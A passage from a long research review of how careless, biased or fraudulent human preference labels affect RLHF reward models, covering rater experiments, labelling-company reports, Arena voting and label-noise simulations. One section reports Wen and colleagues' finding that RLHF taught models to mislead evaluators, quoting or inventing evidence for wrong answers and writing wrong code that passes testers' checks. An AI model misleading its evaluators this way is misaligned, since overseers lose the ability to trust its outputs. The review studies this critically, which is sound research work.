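In the second group, people described the answer they had originally picked, so they had read and remembered at least part of it. They probably wrote from memory without rereading the page. This group and the objections together account for 87 swaps (43.5%) with some sign that the rater paid attention to the original choice. The vague reasons look more like low effort, but Wu sorted only the reasons given after swaps, so we can't compare them with what the same people wrote about answers they really had chosen.

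Eleven of the 50 participants objected to at least one swap during the task, and another nine objected to none but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so 20 (40%) showed some awareness. Participants could object during the task only by writing in the box for reasons, and a paid worker who suspected a software fault might well have preferred to carry on.

Wu argues that silent awareness makes no practical difference, because a rater who notices a swap and doesn't object leaves the same faulty label. But ordinary labelling platforms don't swap answers. They record the rater's original click, which in the experiment came before the swap. A rater could miss the swap whether they had read both answers closely or chosen at random. The 91% figure therefore doesn't measure how often labels are wrong, and it can't be used to estimate how many are reversed in practice, a number that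 Wu's separate experiment on reward models assumes. It does suggest that raters would be poor at catching a misclick or a recording fault, and that a plausible written reason is weak evidence that a rater chose carefully.

Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which is more direct evidence about the original choices. By comparison, Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed 63% of the time. If Wu's participants and the original raters would have made the same choices when careful, and made independent errors equally often, each group would have been wrong on about a third of pairs. Near-ties and differences of taste would lower that estimate.

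### Assertive answers with errors in them

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries. A hidden instruction told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive, and some answers had no such instruction. Prolific workers then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers also checked up to 60 answers of each kind themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, they got these results:

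| Tone | Answers in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers marked the fewest errors in the group where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough because they checked few answers, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The fall in the crowd workers' figures is more reliable because they judged about 300 answers of each kind.

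The crowd's figures also understate how alert individual workers were, because four people checked each answer and the researchers took the majority verdict. If each person had a 30% chance of spotting an error, the majority verdict would catch it only about 22% of the time, counting a two-two split as half an error. That is close to the ratio in the middle row.

Most of these workers were reading the answers. In an earlier round of the study, the researchers sometimes paired an ordinary answer with one written for a different prompt, and workers rated the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time. Checking facts takes more effort, and although the instructions told workers to look claims up on Wikipedia or Google, the task paid £0.60 per pair and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two answers and checking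 each answer for seven kinds of error, which left little time for searches. The workers therefore seem to have missed errors because they put limited effort into checking facts and relied on tone instead. A careful reader who didn't know the subject and couldn't look anything up might also rely on tone.

But the hidden instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and the models refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% normally. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, isolated tone better by changing only a few words. They showed each of 800 Mechanical Turk workers one picture of a social situation with a model's moral verdict and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning contained a planted error. They also varied at random how certain the reasoning sounded, using words like "might" and "perhaps"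 in one version and "definitely" and "obvious" in another.

Workers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. They flagged about 58% of the explanations with planted errors, so these averages appear to include explanations without them. Confident wording may therefore have made workers less willing to report an error, whether or not there was one.

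Haste is unlikely to have caused this effect, because Park and colleagues excluded anyone who finished in under a minute, and the median worker spent 6.8 minutes on a single explanation. A bias that careful readers share fits these times better. It is less clear how much this bias would affect preference labels, because tone hardly changed how much workers agreed with the verdict or trusted the model. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, a separate group gave the cautious answers the lowest scores for overall quality, but those answers also differed in content.

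### The same words, shown in a different way

The largest effect on votes came from changing how answers appeared on screen, not their wording. The French Ministry of Culture runs compar:IA, a public voting website similar to Arena. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor typed a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the software picked at random between showing the stored answer and having the model write a new one, which appeared bit by bit. A new answer typically took 4.3 seconds and a stored one 0.3 seconds.

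In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used this lottery as an experiment. They compared answers to the same prompt in 1,005 votes that picked a winner, and found that instant display lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. They also found 265 answers whose exact text had won or lost votes both when it appeared gradually and when it appeared all at once. On average, these answers won 57% of those votes when shown gradually and 29% when shown all at once.

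Visitors could attach descriptions to their votes. When an identical answer appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. As with Wu's swaps, people cited content to explain choices that had depended partly on something else.

Near-ties explain some of the effect. Many of the repeated prompts were simple questions, such as the capital of France, on which two models may give nearly the same answer. Visitors could declare a tie, and about 36% of voters in the comparison group did. Showing one answer instantly lowered that share by about 10 points, so some people who would otherwise have declared a tie voted against the instant answer. But the effect was larger for longer answers, where there is more to compare. It was 19 points when the answers averaged under 300 characters and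 48 points for the longest group.

Skimming could explain that pattern, if visitors read an answer line by line as it appears but glance over one shown all at once. So could a tendency to value work that people can see being done, since a long answer takes longer to appear. Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data. The effect might be smaller among trained raters, since visitors to a free website have little reason to be thorough.

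A smaller experiment found that speed affects judgments even when all the text appears gradually. Participants in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) watched an AI writing tool produce text at five speeds. They rated quality highest at the medium speed, and some credited the text with more accuracy, detail or depth. Chen and colleagues describe the effect on quality as small. The medium speed was slightly faster than ordinary reading, and people also found it the most comfortable to read, so ease of reading may have affected their opinion of the content.

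### Changing the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a controlled test of question wording. Three groups had the same training and made the same kind of comparison, and only the question differed. One version steered people towards the total reward each option collected, another towards how far each option's decisions fell short of the best available, and the third was neutral. Wu cites this work as evidence that simple changes of wording or display shift raters' preferences. But the participants judged short sequences of actions, so any effect on judgments of text could be much larger or smaller.

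A careful rater answers the question on the screen, and a different question can have a different answer. A rater who ignored the question would be less affected by its wording, so a shift of this kind isn't a sign of low effort.

Hosking and colleagues tried something similar with text. One group of workers scored the overall quality of answers by their own standards, and another did so after checking for a list of errors. In almost every category, the second group's scores followed the marked errors more closely. The researchers conclude that the checklist influenced what people valued. That is plausible, but some of the increase would have occurred anyway, because the second group's quality scores and error marks came from the same people. Anyone who missed an error would usually not have lowered the quality score for it either.

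### The order of the answers

Position can strongly influence people's choices when the options are otherwise identical. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

In preference labelling the effect seems to be much smaller. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) examined labels from Scale AI's raters, who could not call two answers equal. When they combined several raters' choices on each pair, the second answer won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, with no clear winner in the rest. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, which favoured the second answer by 18.5% to 14.8%. A habit of choosing by position would show up in slight preferences because raters with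 a clear favourite have less reason to rely on position.

But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Even if order explains the whole gap, it affected few results, because switching the preference from the first answer to the second in about 2.6% of pairs would produce a gap of the same size.

Randomizing the order of answers keeps stronger models from appearing more often in one position. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that with random positions, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a judge, chose it over 60% of the time. On compar:IA, the left-hand answer won 50% of decisive votes when both answers were new and 49% when both were stored. These results rule out a strong overall preference for one side, but they are weaker evidence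 about individual raters, because a 50-50 split could also come from random clicking or from some people favouring the left and others the right.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, used a better test by showing raters 10% of the pairs again with the two answers reversed. Their choices were over 90% consistent on average, which raters who clicked at random or always chose the same side could not have achieved. This is far above the 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but many of the pairs in *PARIKSHA* may have been easy because some of its models produced gibberish.

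### Judging against the clock

Quick judgments are often less accurate, but that alone doesn't show that time pressure causes errors. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people read texts and judged whether an AI had written them and whether they were true. Judgments that took longer than the median of 34 seconds were right about truth 74.1% of the time and about AI authorship 56.4% of the time. For faster judgments, the figures were 67.3% and 47.8%. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more accurate because they were more knowledgeable or more interested. The paper describes the result as exploratory.

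In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) limited raters' time and paid them more for accurate judgments. They hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. The readers had three minutes per item and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per item to judge whether a model's code worked, and they earned bonuses for confident correct judgments.

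The researchers compared answers from each model before and after RLHF. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to spot:

| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
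| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Lower effort by the evaluators can't explain the increase in errors after RLHF. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The three-minute time limit may still have contributed to the raters' errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, and a person reading 240 words a minute would finish about a fifth of that in the time allowed. Even conscientious raters had to skim or search the passage, and the later model was better at quoting or inventing evidence for a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so we don't know how many of these errors more time would have prevented.

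More time might have helped the programmers less. Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a programmer wrote. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the programmer's tests, so a programmer could do the usual checks properly and still approve them.

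## Reports from labelling companies and public voting sites

Wen and colleagues gave their readers three minutes per item in an experiment. Raters on commercial projects describe limits not much longer, and some lose pay when they exceed them. Most of these accounts come from journalists, a trade union and leaked documents. They are much better evidence about working conditions than about how many labels are wrong.

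### Time limits on paid rating

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, gives the fullest account of time pressure. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Many worked for Telus or GlobalLogic, two companies that supply raters for Google's products.

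Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason, and a third did so frequently every week. Skipping a task doesn't produce a bad label, but it may leave the longest tasks to the raters most willing to rush them.

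A Telus worker said that a rater who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task gets paid for five. At $14 an hour, the rate that two other Telus workers reported, this comes to $7 for an hour of careful work. A former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform described a project with an average target of five minutes, in which one task involved reading, grading and commenting on an essay-length text. At 240 words a minute, reading 1,200 words would take the full five minutes and leave no time to grade or comment. On some Outlier projects, a task expired if it ran past its maximum time, and the worker earned nothing for it.

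Paying a fixed price per pair, as AlpacaFarm did, rewards speed on every pair. A cap on paid time mainly penalizes care on the longest tasks. If raters respond to the cap by skimming, they will probably skim the same long answers every time they see them. This is closer to the version of the care-rate model in which attention is fixed for each pair. In that version, the same level of repeat agreement implies more wrong labels.

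The survey can't show how often time limits change a label. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, and people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Many respondents also did other kinds of work, such as rating search results or moderating content, and the Telus worker's example was a video that might last three hours. But the complaint also appears outside this survey. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, Bloomberg had already interviewed contractors in 2023 who reviewed answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot, at great speed for as little as $14 an hour.

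Some raters also had to judge answers on subjects they didn't understand. Android Authority reports that Google once told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" in a field such as coding or mathematics. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google began encouraging them to judge the parts they did understand. A rater who does this might favour a programming answer for its clear explanation without knowing whether the code works. That rater wouldn't be careless and would probably make the same choice again, so a repeat test wouldn't reveal the problem.

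Poor instructions can also make careful raters inconsistent. In the survey, 46% of respondents said that several times a week or more, they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. An AI fact-checker in Florida described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession. A rater who followed each revision could label the same pair differently from one week to the next.

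### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a 2025 investigation by the business magazine Inc. into Scale AI's work for Google. The investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Scale AI was supposed to staff a programme called Bulba Experts with specialists in relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

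Former contractors said many spammers still got paid. A former manager who reviewed work by contributors said that nobody checked whether contributors held the degrees a project required, and that another team had once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's group. Some of the people Scale AI caught came back by using software that hid their location.

A Scale AI spokesperson called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". It is possible that contributors submitted a lot of spam and Scale AI removed most of it. The internal documents are evidence of what contributors submitted, but we don't know how much of the spam reached Google. The former manager recalled having too few people to track the spammers down, which suggests that some of it did, but this is one person's recollection, and we can't estimate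 a rate from it.

Most of the reported spam was also written work, so it gives no error rate for preference pairs. The share of careless labels could have been higher or lower than the share of written spam. People willing to submit nonsense for money had little reason to read two long answers before choosing between them. Skipping the reading would also have been much harder to catch than submitting gibberish, because a random click looks the same as a considered one.

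Scale AI's own records of misconduct wouldn't reliably measure cheating either, because a count of banned accounts would include workers banned by mistake and miss cheats who were never caught. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets, found by Business Insider, that marked named contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Other files listed people the company had "mistakenly banned". In the union survey, one former Outlier worker described a three-month suspension that ended only when a manager intervened. The worker suspected that an automated system had flagged the account without good reason.

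The person doing the rating may not be the one who signed up. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates a black market in European Outlier accounts. Its reporters watched a seller start to open an account with a Spanish phone number and an internet connection that appeared to come from a Spanish home. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID, so the experiment doesn't show how many false accounts pass that check.

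Someone who buys an account may still be a good rater. According to Inc., Scale AI's memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya and Pakistan. A capable person in one of those countries might buy an account to get work. The recorded nationality or qualifications would then be false, which could mislead researchers who use such records to decide whether a disagreement reflects carelessness or a difference between groups of people.

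### Raters who use chatbots

Some raters have used AI to do part of their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said they saw it "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

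Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

These reports don't always make clear what contractors used the chatbots for. Contractors often write feedback as well as giving ratings. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project on which they read real ChatGPT conversations, rated the answers and criticized them in writing. A contractor could read both answers, make an honest choice and ask a chatbot only to write up the reasons. Futurism provides more direct evidence. It reports that a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate the outputs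 of AI models.

Reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and work that arrives very quickly. They are told not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Scale AI, however, had suggested during the Bulba project that supervisors check entries with a detector called ZeroGPT. When a rater submits only a label, there is no wording or punctuation to check, and speed might help but is a weak clue. The contractors who lost their jobs may therefore be mostly those who used AI to write, while those who used it only to choose labels may have gone unnoticed.

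When raters use chatbots to judge responses, the usual measures of reliability could rise even though the data contains less human judgment. A chatbot will often give the same verdict when it sees the same pair twice, perhaps more often than a tired person would, which could raise repeat agreement. Two raters who paste a pair into the same chatbot will also tend to agree, even if neither has read it, which could raise between-rater agreement.

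If raters copied an AI's verdicts, their errors would be less random. Copying Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would reproduce its tendency to favour the second answer. The developer would also be paying human rates for much cheaper AI verdicts, and might mistake them for human opinion when checking an AI judge.

### Choosing the worse answer on purpose

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they "either pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst output. The contractor called this sabotage but doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

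A random click adds no information, while a deliberately reversed label cancels out a correct one. A rater who clicked at random half the time and deliberately chose the worse answer the other half would pick the better answer on only a quarter of pairs, compared with half for a rater who always clicked at random. However, a rater has to read both answers to pick the worse one reliably. Someone who did so every time could get a perfect score on a test that checks whether raters give the same label when a pair is repeated, and would stand out only by disagreeing with other raters or with known answers.

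The contractor was probably right about the size of the effect. If 300 people do equal amounts of work, one who reverses every label lowers the share of correct labels by at most a third of a percentage point. But if a project collects only one label per pair, nobody else judges the saboteur's pairs, so the wrong labels stay in the data. The interview shows that some raters have this motive, but not how common they are, because it is a single anonymous account.

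### How Arena collects votes

Visitors to public voting sites are unpaid and have no deadline. The best known site is Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe how it worked in 2023 and 2024. A visitor typed a prompt and saw answers from two unnamed models selected by the site. The visitor could continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or both being bad. The site revealed the models' names only after the vote.

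Arena ranks the models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these votes. By October 2024 it had collected about two million votes. Researchers also train and test reward models on votes the site has released, so a careless vote can affect training as well as the public ranking.

Unpaid visitors may be more or less careless than paid raters. They choose their own questions and often want to know the answers. They can also close the page without voting, whereas a bored paid rater has to click something to get paid. On the other hand, visitors lose nothing by voting carelessly, and some may vote at random just to find out which models they were talking to.

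Zhao and colleagues list the safeguards that Arena had in late 2024. Arena used two commercial services to block bots, limited how many votes could come from one network address in a day, automatically filtered out low-quality data, and compared each user's ratings with past patterns to find unusual voters. These measures mainly target bots and deliberate vote rigging rather than carelessness, so a real person who clicks at random on three pairs and leaves would pass nearly all of them.

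Finding careless voters is also difficult because the site recognizes people by their network address. Several people in an office may share one address, and one person may have different addresses at home and at work. Even if the site could identify everyone perfectly, many random votes would be hidden by near-ties.

### Replacing a tenth of the votes

To find out how much random voting could matter, Zhao and colleagues ran a simulation on about 55,000 Arena votes covering 64 models. They treated the ranking from the recorded votes as the true one. They then replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones, as if careless visitors had cast them, and recalculated the positions of three models:

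| Model | Original position | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

In the simulation with 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate the true share of random votes, because nobody had studied how much effort ordinary visitors make.

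As in the coin-flip model, random votes pull every contest towards a draw. This makes the leaders look less dominant but mostly preserves the order. Random votes also add luck, because some models happen to receive more of them than others. Luck is the more likely cause of the five-place moves. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which is hard to explain as a steady effect of carelessness.

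The average model in the dataset took part in about 1,700 votes. If a model won half of them, replacing 170 with coin flips would typically shift its win rate by about half a percentage point. That is less than the win rate's existing standard error of about 1.2 points, which comes from the small number of votes. A shift that small can move a model five places only if many models in the middle of the table have nearly equal scores, in which case its original position wasn't reliable either.

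Random votes shift win rates less when each model has more votes. The log that Chen and colleagues used contains about 1.8 million votes on 129 models, or roughly 28,000 per model. With that many votes, the same 10% share of random votes would shift a typical model's win rate only about a quarter as far. The win rates of rarely sampled models would still shift more easily, because each random vote makes up a larger share of their record.

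Zhao and colleagues make the same point about their three models, which together appeared in less than 10% of the votes. But three average models out of 64 would appear in about 9% of votes, so this figure alone doesn't show that these models were unusually rare.

All of this assumes that careless visitors vote at random. If they favour longer answers instead, their votes will push particular models up or down, and collecting more votes won't help.

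### Voters whose standards rose

Chen and colleagues looked for changes in voters' behaviour over time in about 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes for a given pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

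Growing carelessness is a poor explanation for the rise in the share of "both are bad" votes from 15.5% to 23.3%. A visitor who clicked the four buttons at random would choose "both are bad" 25% of the time, so random clicking alone could produce the rise only if about four-fifths of the votes became random. The stronger model would then lose most of its advantage, but its share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

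Chen and colleagues conclude that people became pickier as they got used to better AI. Votes from the same network address became harsher over time, so the change didn't come only from new visitors replacing old ones. Even an attentive person might therefore be inconsistent, accepting an answer in 2023 and rejecting the same answer a year later because their standard has risen. The change affected whether voters found either answer acceptable, with little sign that it affected which one they preferred. It therefore matters more for labels that record whether an answer is good enough than for choices between two answers.

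The steady result for the stronger model is also the best evidence that random voting on Arena was not increasing quickly, because more random clicks would have moved that model's share towards 50%. But the margin of error allows a fall of about a quarter of a point a month, or nearly two points between January and mid-August 2024. If careful voters chose the stronger model 65% of the time, random clicks could have grown from nothing to roughly 13% of the votes that picked a winner without causing a larger fall. The test also cannot detect a constant share of random votes, however high, because it would produce no trend.

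## What random errors do to a reward model

Random votes on Arena pull every contest towards a draw but mostly preserve the ranking, and random labels affect a reward model similarly. They shrink the gap between two answers' scores but, on average, don't change which one scores higher. The damage can be small with enough labels, but it grows when labels are scarce or the answers are close. The usual accuracy tests can miss it.

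### How coin flips shrink the score gap

In the coin-flip model, an answer A that careful raters would choose 90% of the time wins only 74% of the labels when the care rate η is 0.6. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a share into a score gap by taking its log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of A's share divided by B's:

careful labels: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

labels with coin flips: ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05

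The gap falls by more than half, but A still scores higher. This holds for any pair, because A's observed share is above 50% whenever its share among careful raters is, as long as η is above zero. Large gaps lose proportionally more than small ones:

| Gap from careful labels | Gap from labels with η = 0.6 | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 2.2 | 1.05 | 48% |
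| 4 | 1.32 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.39 | 17% |

No answer can win more than 80% of these labels, so the gap between two answers' rewards can't exceed ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The gap is therefore almost the same whether an answer is clearly better or overwhelmingly better.

The shrunken gaps also stop adding up. Suppose A is 4 points better than B, and B is 4 points better than C. The labels imply a gap of 1.32 for each of those pairs and 1.39 between A and C, but the two gaps of 1.32 add up to 2.64. The model's scores can't match all three gaps, and if raters compare all three pairs equally often, A ends up about 1.9 above C. Now add a fourth answer, D, which is slightly better than A but which raters compare only with C. D ends up 1.39 above C and therefore below A. So random errors preserve the order of two answers that raters compare directly, but they can reverse the order of answers that are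 linked only through comparisons with other answers.

Shrinkage alone does no harm in best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning weighs the score against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A developer can lower the penalty to compensate, but no single adjustment will restore gaps that shrank by different proportions. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) point out in *Provably Robust DPO* that flips distort the log-odds in DPO too, and propose a corrected loss.

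### What it takes to average the errors out

A random guess matches a careful judgment half the time, so the flip rate ε is (1 − η)/2, and η is 1 − 2ε. A flip rate of 50% means pure guessing. Above 50%, the reward model would learn to prefer worse answers.

When each pair has only one label, errors cancel out only across similar pairs. For example, thousands of pairs may contrast an answer that addresses the question with one that doesn't. The reward model learns from the surplus of correct labels over wrong ones, which is proportional to 1 − 2ε.

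Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, for their corrected version of DPO and a simplified kind of language model, flips multiply the limit on the error by 1/(1 − 2ε). The limit also falls with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many:

| Flip rate | Care rate | Labels needed, compared with error-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
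| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The 68% repeat agreement among ordinary users implied a flip rate of 20% or 32%, depending on how attention is assumed to lapse. At 32%, a developer would need nearly eight times as many labels as with no flips.

Random errors do more harm when the two answers are close in quality. Suppose there are 25 labels, all on pairs where the choice depends on the same difference. If careful raters would choose the better answer 90% of the time, a care rate of 0.6 raises the chance that most of the labels are wrong from practically zero to about 0.5%. If careful raters would choose it only 60% of the time, the chance rises from 15% to 27%. Random errors can therefore leave a reward model good at rejecting nonsense but poor at choosing between two decent answers.

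*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) reaches a similar result for DPO and related methods. In Im and Li's analysis, the number of labels needed also depends on how tightly the examples cluster in the model's internal representations. They tested this on two sets of statements about AI behaviour, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make "acausal trades", which are bargains between agents that cannot communicate.

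In Llama-3.1-8B, the average representations of the positive and negative examples were more than three times as far apart for the trading statements as for the safety ones. Accuracy on the safety statements began to fall at a lower flip rate than accuracy on the trading statements, and it fell almost linearly. Both tasks are much simpler than comparing two long answers. The distance between representations also depends on the model, so a pair that is easy for people may still be hard for the model to learn from.

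### Accuracy hides the loss

Wu measured the shrinkage directly, using Anthropic's full 2022 collection of 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs, left the test labels alone, and trained two types of reward model on each version, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

The reward margin is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected test answers. It halved when Wu flipped 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. By the shrinkage formula, small gaps should halve at a flip rate of 25% and large ones somewhat earlier, so Gemma's margin shrank less than the formula predicts. But the 32.6% is a rough figure, because Wu read both halfway points off fitted curves, took no measurements between 30% and 50%, and trained Gemma only three times at each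 flip rate.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model favours the answer that the rater chose, changed much less:

| Labels flipped | Loss of accuracy | Test pairs on which the preference differed from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The model trained with 10% flips lost only 0.9 points of accuracy, but it preferred a different answer from the clean model on one pair in nine. Some of these differences corrected the clean model's errors and others introduced new ones, so they largely cancelled out in the accuracy figure. The flips may not have caused all of the differences, because two models trained on the same clean labels can also disagree on close pairs.

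Since guessing gives 50% accuracy and pure noise lowered accuracy by 17.4 points, the model trained on clean data was right about 67% of the time. The 4.5 points lost at 30% noise were therefore about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

Errors in the test labels hide even more of the damage. Im and Li cite earlier work that put the error rate in this collection at 25 to 30%. If a random quarter of the test labels were wrong, a real loss of 1.8 points would show up as 0.9. Wu assumes a lower error rate, 10 to 15%, and notes that the deliberate flips come on top of it. The two rates can't just be added, because flipping a wrong label corrects it. On Wu's assumption, the margin halved at total error rates of roughly 23 to 26% for DeBERTa and 36 to 38% for Gemma.

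Wu could detect even the 10% corruption statistically by training several models and comparing them with models trained on the original labels. A developer whose labels contain errors from the start can't make this comparison because they have no clean version of the labels.

### Errors on close pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels in two targeted ways. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, but flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. After the small-margin flips, DeBERTa disagreed with the clean model on 40% of test pairs, almost as often as a model trained on pure guesses.

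This is surprising, because reversing a near-tie should change little. Wu suggests that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. But the experiment reversed every label in the closest group, whereas a rater who guessed on those pairs would reverse only about half. Consistent reversals also can't average out, since each additional one trains the model toward the same error.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compared more realistic error patterns. They flipped labels uniformly in one version and flipped close pairs more often in two others. All three did similar harm at the same overall flip rate. In the two versions that flipped close pairs more often, the better answer was still more likely to win each comparison, unlike in Wu's reversed pairs. Careless rating of close pairs probably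 resembles these versions more than Wu's reversals.

An earlier result seems to contradict Wu's. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preferences significantly hurt a reward model, and that flipping their labels helped. This is probably because many of those labels were wrong. A weak measured preference can mean that the two answers are close or that the label is wrong, and flipping the label helps only if it is wrong.

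### Choosing the best of many answers

A reward model in use has to find good answers among many, which is harder than comparing two. Wu tested this with best-of-n selection. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, the reward models selected the answers they scored highest from groups of up to 64, and the clean reward model graded the selected answers. Selection raised the grade by 0.335 over a random choice when the training labels were clean, but by effectively zero when half the labels were flipped.

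A model trained on pure guesses learns nothing about quality, so that result was predictable. The gain also shrank progressively as the flip rate rose, which is the useful evidence. But the grader was trained on Anthropic's original labels and shared their errors, so a human judge might have seen a smaller or larger decline.

The problem couldn't be detected from the scores alone. Even the model trained on pure guesses gave its picks higher scores as n rose, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of 4. Its scores weren't entirely random, since they tended to rise with the length of the answer, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

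If quality and reward model scores both follow bell curves, the highest-scoring of 64 answers should be about 2.3 standard deviations above average in quality when the scores track quality perfectly. If the correlation between score and quality is only 0.5, the expected gain halves to about 1.2 standard deviations, and at zero correlation it disappears.

In that calculation, adding more candidates never makes the result worse. In practice it can, because a reward model may badly overrate a few unusual answers, and a larger search is more likely to find them. Dubois and colleagues tested whether random errors cause this problem, called overoptimization, by flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of their simulated labels. With no flips, picking from more answers kept improving the result. Quality eventually fell when 25% of labels were flipped, but not at 17.5%, and the problem generally grew with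 the flip rate.

AlpacaFarm replaced half the labels with coin tosses, which corresponds to a care rate of 0.5 and an error rate of 25%. It used this rate partly because models trained on real human labels also showed overoptimization. The 25% therefore reproduces one effect of human labels but does not measure how often raters were wrong.

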